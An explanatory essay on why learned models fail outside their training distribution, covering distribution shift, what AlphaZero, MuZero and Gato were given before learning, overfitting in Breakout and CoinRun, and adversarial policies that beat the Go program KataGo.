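# Why machine learning tends to fail outside the problem it was trained on

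## What does it mean for a learned model to generalise?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Learned models now recognise faces, translate between languages, write software and beat the best human players at chess and Go. But these models can do very well on the problem their developers set and then do badly when the problem changes, even in a way that a person would barely notice. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by the AI researcher François Chollet, gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training photographs did not include sofas.

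A model generalises when it succeeds on cases it did not learn from. Researchers disagree about how far models can generalise, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a learning program does.

### Learning from examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, illustrate generalisation with a spam filter. The developers start with a training set of e-mails that users have marked as spam or legitimate. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the e-mail and y is the mark. A naive program could store every message marked as spam and block exact copies. It would make no mistakes on the training set but would be nearly useless, since new spam usually differs from old spam by at least a few words. The developers want a rule h that takes any e-mail x and returns a guess h(x) of its mark.

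To compare rules they need a score. A loss function assigns a number to each guess, higher for worse mistakes. For spam it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for the prediction of a quantity it is often the square of the difference between prediction and truth. What the developers care about is the average loss over all the e-mail that could arrive, with each kind weighted by how often it comes. That average is the risk:

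R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)]

Here E stands for the expected value over the distribution P from which the pairs (x, y) come. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows P. The developers can compute the average loss on their n training examples, the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n examples

The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the lowest empirical risk. In a neural network, each setting of the network's numerical parameters defines a candidate rule, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

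Expecting a rule with a low average loss on old examples to do well on new ones relies on the assumption that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution ("i.i.d.", for independently and identically distributed), as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains. If that holds, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as n grows. If the family of candidate rules is also not too rich for the amount of data, the rule with the lowest empirical risk will have close to the lowest true risk in the family.

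Developers check the result by keeping some examples out of training. Suppose the filter errs on 200 of 10,000 held-out e-mails drawn from P. Its error rate on e-mail from P is then very probably between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, and the developers don't need to know how the filter works to make this estimate. If the e-mail starts to come from another distribution Q, for example because spammers have changed their methods, the developers need to know the risk under Q. The held-out sample gives no information about that risk unless they also know how P and Q are related. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the distribution shared by training and deployment as a contract that deployment often breaks.

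Published results often don't clearly distinguish between generalising to new data from familiar conditions and generalising to new conditions. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review of research on predicting the condition of machinery, found that most reported evidence for generalisation came from held-out data within conditions the training set covered. Studies almost never directly targeted generalisation to new conditions or new machines.

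### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows how wide the gap can be. Let the truth be y = x², let x fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the candidate rules be straight lines, h(x) = ax + b, with squared error as the loss. With plenty of examples, training amounts to choosing a and b so as to minimise the average of (x² − ax − b)² over the interval. Setting the derivatives with respect to b and a to zero gives two equations:

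1/3 = a/2 + b

1/4 = a/3 + b/2

The solution is a = 1 and b = −1/6, so the learned model is h(x) = x − 1/6.

Between 0 and 1 this is a decent model. Its error is never more than 1/6, which it reaches at the two ends, and its average squared error is 1/180. Testing it on new points from the interval would confirm this. At x = 10 the model predicts 9.83, but the true value is 100, so the squared error is about 8,130, roughly one and a half million times the average on the interval. More examples from between 0 and 1 would not help, because the line already fits that interval as well as a line can.

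Extrapolation is possible with the right family of rules, but the developers chose the wrong one. If they had allowed parabolas, three noise-free examples would have fixed the curve, and the prediction at x = 10 would have been exactly 100. They could not have chosen parabolas from the data alone, though, since a function equal to x² up to x = 1 and to zero beyond that fits every training and held-out example just as well.

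*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using images whose top-left pixel is always red. The network might have learned to report the animal, or to report the animal if the pixel is red and the opposite animal if it is yellow. Both rules are about equally easy to represent in a network, and no training or held-out image distinguishes them. On images with a yellow pixel, however, the first rule is always right and the second always wrong. This is a modern version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. He asked why green emeralds should count as evidence that emeralds are green rather than "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards.

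As Aaronson and colleagues also say, nobody seriously expects a practical network to fail because of that pixel. So the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the network will fail. How a model behaves outside the training distribution depends on which rules its learning algorithm favours by default. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, favouring rules that use few features is enough for the model to succeed.

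### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Cases that the training distribution would rarely or never produce are called out-of-distribution. Researchers classify shifts by which probabilities change.

Covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but not P(y given x), the relation between input and answer. The parabola is an example, since y = x² always holds and only the range of x changes. Tamang and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs of dogs in front of grass, then given one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which deals with medical measurements that signal disease, illustrates covariate shift with a degree-four polynomial that keeps working when the inputs shift. A straight line fitted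 to the same data can improve if training gives more weight to the examples most relevant to the new inputs, but this requires the training data to contain relevant examples. For the parabola, putting all the weight on points next to x = 1 yields the line 2x − 1, which predicts 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, changes P(y), the frequency of each answer, while P(x given y) stays fixed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses the example of dengue, a viral fever. In an outbreak more patients have dengue, but those who have it show the same temperatures and blood counts as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pattern of symptoms occurs in 80 per cent of dengue patients and 10 per cent of the others. When 5 per cent of patients have dengue, a patient with the pattern has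 about a 30 per cent chance of having it. When an outbreak raises the share to 40 per cent, that chance rises to about 84 per cent. A model that learned the lower figure will underestimate the probability of dengue during the outbreak. If the clinic knows the new share, it can use Bayes' rule to correct the model's probabilities without retraining.

Concept shift changes P(y given x) itself, so the same input now calls for a different answer, and adjusting for frequency cannot correct this. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches in chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Even careful study of the older images could not have revealed this change.

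These types of shift can overlap. Label shift also changes P(y given x), as the dengue figures show. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time when the label is deterministic, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds a condition to its definition of covariate shift to keep the two separate. More can change for agents that learn by trial and reward. According to *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the change may be in the starting situations, what the agent observes, the effects of its actions or the rewards, most of which belong to the formal definition of the agent's problem, its Markov decision process.

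If the difference is large enough, it is more natural to speak of a new domain. A domain is a family of cases with a common source or subject, such as one hospital's scans, one game or school mathematics. In the formal definition that Tamang and colleagues use, a domain is a space of possible inputs and a probability distribution over it, and a task is a set of possible answers and a function that predicts them. Transfer is the effect of training in one domain on performance in another. It is positive if a network that has learned to recognise cars then needs fewer pictures to learn trucks, and negative if the earlier training makes it worse at trucks. Measuring transfer therefore requires a comparison with a model that lacked the earlier training, since a good score in the new domain does not by itself show that the earlier training had any effect.

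### Degrees of generalisation

These definitions describe what changes, but not how much novelty a system can handle. Chollet proposed a scale for that. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 essay on the blog of the Keras software library, he contrasted local with extreme generalisation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) added broad generalisation between them and gave fuller definitions.

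Local generalisation is the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on a dense sample of examples. A classifier has it if it can sort unseen pictures of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a domestic robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee, a test he credits to Wozniak. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of this outside biology.

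The 2017 essay illustrates the two ends with a moon landing. A deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right launch parameters, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they start with centuries of recorded physics.

Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is to situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is to situations new to its developers as well. If a programmer foresees a difficulty and writes in the solution, the programmer has done the generalising for the program. By the same reasoning, Chollet classes tests on unseen video game levels as tests of local generalisation when the levels are new samples from a known distribution. He introduced his ARC puzzles in the 2019 paper as an attempt at a better test.

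### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that machine learning stays local has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that learned models tend to fail outside their local problem, which is the task defined by the training distribution or, for an agent, by a given set of states, actions and rewards. The strong form is that they must fail there, however much data or computing power is used.

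Chollet's 2017 essay is an early statement of something close to the strong form. He wrote that no amount of training data would enable a deep network to do work that requires reasoning, such as programming, and that no one could train one to read a description of a software product and produce the code. This prediction failed, and people now commonly use language models to write code from a description. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes current models as able to carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight. Chollet's own position has also changed. The recent edition of *Deep Learning with Python* still applies the argument to large language models with fixed parameters, but says that everything changed in 2024, with systems that search for solutions or adjust their parameters while they work on a test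 problem.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) defends a more careful version of the strong form, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its internal representation has the same structure as the mechanism that produced the data, however accurate it is within the training region. The straight line above fails this criterion and the parabola meets it. This leaves open the possibility that a trained model will generalise, but much depends on how often ordinary training finds the right structure, and the criterion alone can't tell us that.

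Others defend something closer to the weak form. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* (2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that language models generalise poorly. He attributes this to a shortage of data on most economically valuable skills. The same article cites Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher who thinks the latest models are becoming more specialised, though with only about 40 per cent confidence. Transformer describes a similar split among sceptics. Some believe that language models' structure will always prevent them from representing the world as people do, while others suspect the problem is how developers train them, which might be fixable.

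The weak form of the claim is about how often and how badly models fail, so each measurement on a changed problem can count for or against it. The strong form is universal, so a single clear success outside the training distribution would refute it, though that success would barely affect the weak form. No number of failures can prove the strong form, since the next model may succeed, so its defenders need an argument from how such models work.

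It is hard to tell whether a model has generalised. According to the review of machinery research, adding simulated data widens the training distribution, so a model may seem to generalise better only because its training data already contained cases like the test cases. Outsiders can seldom check whether this happened with a language model trained on much of the public internet.

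## What is a program like AlphaZero given before it starts to learn?

It is much easier to find out what a game-playing program started with. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and defeated a champion program in each game. Its designers published a list of all the knowledge of the games they had built into it.

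### States, actions and rewards

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by labelled examples. Researchers usually state such a problem as a Markov decision process, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines by five components, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states the agent can be in.
- A is the set of moves open to the agent, or action space.
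- P gives the probability of each next state, for a given state and action.
- R gives the reward, a single number.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a value DeepMind later used for video games, a point scored 1,000 steps from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a point scored now.

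Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat. A ten-row table lists every transition with its probability and reward. For the learner, this table defines everything that can happen in the office, and it doesn't include events such as finding a door locked.

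The process is "Markov" if the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In chess, the state must include more than the arrangement of the pieces, since a player may not castle after moving the king, and a position that occurs three times is a draw. From one player's side, the opponent's reply is part of the transition.

### The training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network with parameters θ that takes a position s and produces two outputs:

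(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The vector p holds a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions that earlier simulations have examined. In each position s it takes the move a with the highest value of

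Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through a, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for a. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have taken a, and N(s) is the total over all moves from s. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reuses AlphaZero's constants for board games and gives C as 1.25 plus a logarithmic term that is still below 0.05 after 800 simulations.

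In an invented example, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the program has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 79 visits and an average value of 0.55, for a score of about 0.63. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.50, for a score of about 0.75. The next simulation takes B because the program has barely tried it, even though its average value is slightly lower. If five more visits leave B's average value at 0.50, its score falls just below A's and the search returns to A.

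When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. If the game is over in that position, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. After the last simulation, the program calculates new move probabilities, π, from the share of visits each move received, and draws its move from π. It repeats this for each side in turn until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.

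Every position from the game becomes a training example, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's own move probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages large parameters. So the network learns to produce at once what the search needed 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from better guesses. According to the introduction to Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview about rebuilding AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, the search suggests a strictly better action at every move. "Strictly" is probably too strong, since a search that relies on a poor network can go wrong, but the results show that this training works. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the version published in *Science*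 in 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against the champion program Stockfish.

### What the designers supplied

AlphaZero started with "no domain knowledge except the game rules", according to the 2017 abstract. That is a fair description, since earlier chess programs also relied on evaluation rules, opening books and endgame tables that experts had refined over decades. But the game rules are themselves a great deal of domain knowledge.

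Most importantly, the rules gave AlphaZero an exact simulator. Each of the 800 simulations it ran before a move depended on knowing precisely what position each possible move would lead to. The program could explore a disastrous line of play without affecting the actual game.

The designers also fixed the action space. In Go it has 19 × 19 + 1 = 362 entries, one for a stone on each point of the board and one for passing. In chess it has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672. For each of the 64 squares from which a piece might start, there are 56 moves in a straight line (eight directions and up to seven squares), 8 knight's moves and 9 ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. Most of these are illegal in any given position. At the start of a game, for example, White has only 20 legal moves. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, so AlphaZero did not have to learn rules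 such as that a bishop cannot jump over a pawn.

AlphaZero is given a board encoding that satisfies the Markov condition, because someone who knew the rules worked out which facts about the past could affect the result. The chess network receives 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, which record where each type of piece stood over the last eight positions, whether castling is still legal, how often the position has occurred and how many moves have passed without progress.

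Every game AlphaZero played had a definite result. The rules of each game determine the result when play finishes, and the designers added rules for games that ran too long. Chess and shogi games counted as draws, and Go games were scored by a fixed counting rule.

Finally, the program could start a new game any number of times. The 2017 chess training took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and used 44 million games. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Eric Jang told Dwarkesh that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, cut the computation needed about forty-fold, though opponents later found ways to beat KataGo that its self-play had not prepared it for.

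### One algorithm and three networks

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, starting from random parameters each time. They reused the learning algorithm and nearly all its settings. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one architecture can play three such different games.

A network trained for one game could not have been reused for another, if only because the formats differ. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 × 8 as input and produces 4,672 move probabilities, while the Go network takes 17 grids of 19 × 19 and produces 362. Matching the formats would not have solved the problem, because a parameter in the chess network contributes to good play only in combination with the other parameters, with inputs that stand for chess pieces and with outputs that stand for chess moves. An output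 that means "move this piece three squares forward" has no counterpart in Go, where stones do not move.

Researchers could test for transfer by keeping the middle layers of the chess network, attaching new input and output layers, and training the result on Go, but Silver and colleagues report no such test. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats reusing an algorithm, sharing one set of weights across games and transferring to an unseen game as separate achievements, and AlphaZero demonstrated only the first. In Chollet's terms, the developers did most of the generalising from Go to chess.

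### What MuZero did without

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned without the exact simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves there and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all of this with a learned model. One part of its network turns the observed board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second part predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible action. A third produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately.

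MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record for average score on 57 Atari video games, where the researchers gave it no simulator to plan with. In Go, MuZero kept improving when searches ran up to a hundred times longer than in training, because its learned model was good enough. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, and the researchers suspect the model was less accurate there.

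MuZero's designers still supplied its set of actions, and the program could still check which moves were legal in the actual position, though not in positions it reached only in its search. The game still provided the score or the result, and it could be restarted on demand. It also enforced the rules during play, which let MuZero learn them. Training on an Atari game took 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play. Schrittwieser and colleagues present the method as a step towards robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants, where no perfect simulator exists. But in those fields, ten years of trial and error may be as hard to get as a simulator.

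### Gato and its successors

MuZero's parameters also differed from game to game. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) tried the opposite approach with Gato, a single network with one set of weights for 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captions and conversation. They converted everything into tokens, which are numbered units such as pieces of words, patches of an image, button presses or joint movements, and trained the network to predict the next token of text or action. Gato learned its control tasks by imitating recordings of specialist agents, most of which had each learned their own task, rather than by trial and reward.

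Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. This shows that one network can hold many policies, but not that any policy helped with another. Sharing a network across tasks seems to have hurt its performance on Atari, where Gato beat the average human score in 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44.

To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with networks that had less pretraining or none. Pretraining on all the data gave the best results for swinging up a pole and for a simulated assembly task. Pretraining on text and images alone made the network worse at the assembly task than no pretraining, a case of negative transfer. Pretraining on similar 3D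 worlds alone was enough to approach the maximum score in a task of collecting apples in a 3D world. Pretraining didn't help with the Atari game Boxing, even though the pretraining data contained dozens of other Atari games, and a network with random initial parameters seemed to do better.

The most impressive gain was on the real robot. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. After fine-tuning that included 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task in 60 per cent of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5 per cent. This is strong evidence of transfer, but the two tasks share a robot, a camera view and most of the required movements. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one model.

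Developers have since begun to build agents like Gato on large pretrained models instead of training them from scratch. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) attributes this change to the amount of computation that training from scratch requires. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such agent, which picked up objects in 83 per cent of attempts in simulated scenes it had not seen.

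Tests on unseen games have also become more common, and they do find transfer. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Its success rate on unseen games was up to 52 per cent higher than that of models trained from scratch. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 20 successes in 100 attempts to about 30. *GameWAM* (2026) describes a model that learned Minecraft and then played VoxeLibre, a similar game, with no further training. It chopped down a tree in 85 per cent of attempts but killed a cow in only 10 per cent. The researchers had to write a translation between the two games' controls, and they left out tasks that used menus because the menus differed too much.

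### When nobody has set up the problem

Suppose a head teacher has to respond to falling attendance at her school. She has no list of possible moves. She could telephone parents, ask the council to change a bus timetable, start a breakfast club or look into bullying, but the best step may be one that nobody has thought of yet. She can't simulate the effect of a breakfast club 800 times, or replay the autumn term if it goes badly. She can measure the attendance rate, but it would also rise if staff stopped recording absences, so a higher rate wouldn't prove that more pupils were coming to school. There is also no final position that marks the end of the problem.

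Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes part of this contrast as the difference between closed and open worlds. In a closed world, developers assume they will use the agent in the environment where they trained it. That assumption is reasonable for board games but not for driving. The head teacher's case is harder than driving, because a car at least has a steering wheel, pedals and a destination.

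A Markov decision process could describe the head teacher's situation too. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows an action to be as large as deciding to go to graduate school, and a state to include anything that one might know and find useful. But somebody has to choose the states, actions and rewards before learning starts. The inventors of chess did most of this work centuries ago, whereas the head teacher has to do it herself. The chapter calls the choice of representation "more art than science", and it also says that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to decide.

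### Text as an action space

This contrast fits the game programs well but current language models only in part, because language models act by writing text and calling tools. A language model still formally has a fixed action space, since at each step it picks one token from a vocabulary, which in Gato's case had 32,000 entries for text. But a sequence of tokens can be a letter to a parent, a program, a search query or a command to other software, so the vocabulary places almost no limit on what the model can attempt. It could propose the breakfast club and, with the right tools, book the hall. *Game-TARS* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agents that use a computer. It gives the agent general mouse and keyboard operations, which work in any ordinary program, instead of a list of moves for each game.

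A small, fixed action space therefore no longer distinguishes learned systems from people. But developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning still supply most of the other things that AlphaZero's designers supplied.

Developers choose the tasks a language model trains on. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) adds to the decision process a distribution of starting states, ρ₀, which for a language model is the collection of training prompts. Developers also supply the reward, for example by comparing the model's final answer with a known one, running tests on its code, or using a second model trained on people's ratings. An attempt ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the model can attempt the same problem many times.

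A language model also has an exact simulator, like AlphaZero's, in a limited sense. If the model only writes text, the next state is the old text plus one token. Once it calls tools, the next state depends on what the tools return, so developers usually train it in an isolated computer environment that they can reset. They can't do this when an agent works with a person's real files or customers.

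AlphaZero's search gives it a target for every move, whereas simple reinforcement learning on a language model, as Dwarkesh notes, has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. This makes the reward at the end matter even more. Reliable rewards are easiest to build where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding. For a problem such as school attendance, developers would first have to decide what counts as success, then wait a term to find out whether a single attempt had worked.

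## Why do game-playing agents fail when the game changes a little?

DeepMind tested AlphaZero and MuZero on the same games they had trained on, so the results don't show how well either program would play a slightly different game. Other researchers have tested this kind of change by altering a game after training or by keeping some of its levels out of training.

### Breakout with the paddle moved

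In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an agent on the standard game with A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method. They tested it without further training on versions where the ball and bricks behaved the same but the layout differed. In one they raised the paddle by a few pixels, and in another they put a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around.

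The A3C agent averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle and 9.6 with the wall. Kansky and colleagues' own system, which had trained on a smaller version of Breakout, averaged 41 and 35, close to its 36 on the standard game. It plans using learned rules of cause and effect for the objects on the screen, and these rules were the same in every variation. A3C learns a policy that maps the screen directly to a move, and the old moves no longer suited the new layouts. Kansky and colleagues say that people have no trouble with such changes, but they did not test this, and people already know a good deal about balls and walls.

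This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers give no score for the A3C agent on standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered its score. They trained it on 200,000 frames, a hundred-thousandth of what MuZero used for one Atari game, so it may have played badly even before the changes. Their own system also received a list of objects instead of a raw image. When they gave A3C similar information, its average score rose to 11 with the raised paddle but fell to 8 with the wall. All of A3C's scores varied widely between games.

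Another of their tests avoids the first two problems. They trained both systems on a version where bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one, with the colours scattered at random. Once both systems had stopped improving, the researchers put all the harmful bricks on one side. A3C showed no preference for the good side, so it had apparently learned to hit bricks without learning to aim for the right ones. It averaged −3.8 points, or 1.6 when given the object information, while the researchers' system averaged 5.8.

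### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wrote a game called CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure this kind of failure more carefully. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates each level from a random number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on a new level every time, for 256 million time steps each, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by two types of network, the second deeper than the first.

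| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent that had nearly mastered 100 levels failed on a third of new ones, even though the new levels came from the same distribution. It had overfitted, meaning that it had fitted peculiarities of the levels it trained on. Training ran for 256 million steps, and no attempt lasts more than 1,000 steps, so the agent played each of the 100 levels at least 2,500 times on average. It still had only 100 examples of how levels can differ. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap in performance between old and new mazes closed only when the agent trained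 on around 100,000 mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Larger networks did better on new levels. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order and had to complete each level to reach the next, which is roughly how researchers train agents on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. High Atari scores from such training are therefore poor evidence of general skill, even at that one game.

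These experiments also show that training on more varied levels fixes the problem. But this only helps with new levels of the kind the generator produces, and someone has to write the generator.

### The weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, the open-source Go program, gets an endless supply of new games by playing against itself, which might seem to protect it from this kind of overfitting. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The training loop was much like AlphaZero's, except that the adversary always played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random parameters and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

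The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost every game.

They repeated the training against the protected version, and the new adversary learned a different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it and filling the empty points next to it. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed loop, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole group. According to Wang and colleagues, even a player with a few months' experience might have found the moves to save the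 group.

This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation in the search). The researchers estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. Searching more lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

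The adversary is a weak Go player. On a public server, it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. Another, an expert player, studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, and he also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a huge advantage. The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

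### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the loop attack was under way. This seemed to have worked by May 2023, when the adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against retrained networks, adding about 50 per cent to its training computation. After this, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the loop attack.

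The developers kept adding positions until the share reached a few tenths of a per cent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network. New adversaries beat both. One adversary, which did not use loops, got the December network to give away two stones repeatedly and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it was less effective against deep search.

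Up to mid-2024, the defences worked against the attack they were designed for but not against new ones. This doesn't prove that a defence is impossible. Wang and colleagues found that the retrained network took more computation to beat, and they think that much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

### Does it matter if the failures are rare?

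One objection is that a search for the worst case reveals little about ordinary play, because any complex program has flaws and an opponent that trains long enough against a frozen copy will find one. Good evidence supports part of this objection. Looped groups are normally very rare, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the roughly three years that enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo. Playing strangely is also not enough to beat it. The researchers tried random moves, moves around the edge of the board and mirroring KataGo's moves, and none of these worked well once KataGo searched even four positions per move.

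Suppose a fatal loop arises by chance in one ordinary game in 10,000 (an invented figure). It would lower KataGo's win rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, and a test of 1,000 games would miss it nine times out of ten. The objection is correct for someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games. But the risk depends on which positions come up, and an opponent who knows how to create the loop can do so in almost every game.

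The objection also doesn't apply to CoinRun, where nobody searched for difficult levels. The new levels were random draws from the same generator, and agents trained on 100 levels still failed on a third of them. The attack on KataGo also helps us understand what the network learned. A beginner's method of checking whether a group is in danger works for any shape, including loops, but KataGo's method works only for the shapes that usually occur. In some positions, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop and drastically changed KataGo's evaluation, even though it made almost no difference to the game.

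### An agent's own play limits its experience

In ordinary supervised learning, the developers collect the training examples, but in reinforcement learning, the agent's policy determines which states it visits and therefore what it learns from. The Procgen agents that trained on levels in a fixed order could not practise the tenth level until they could complete the ninth. KataGo learned from games between copies of itself, and those copies didn't set traps that KataGo couldn't detect.

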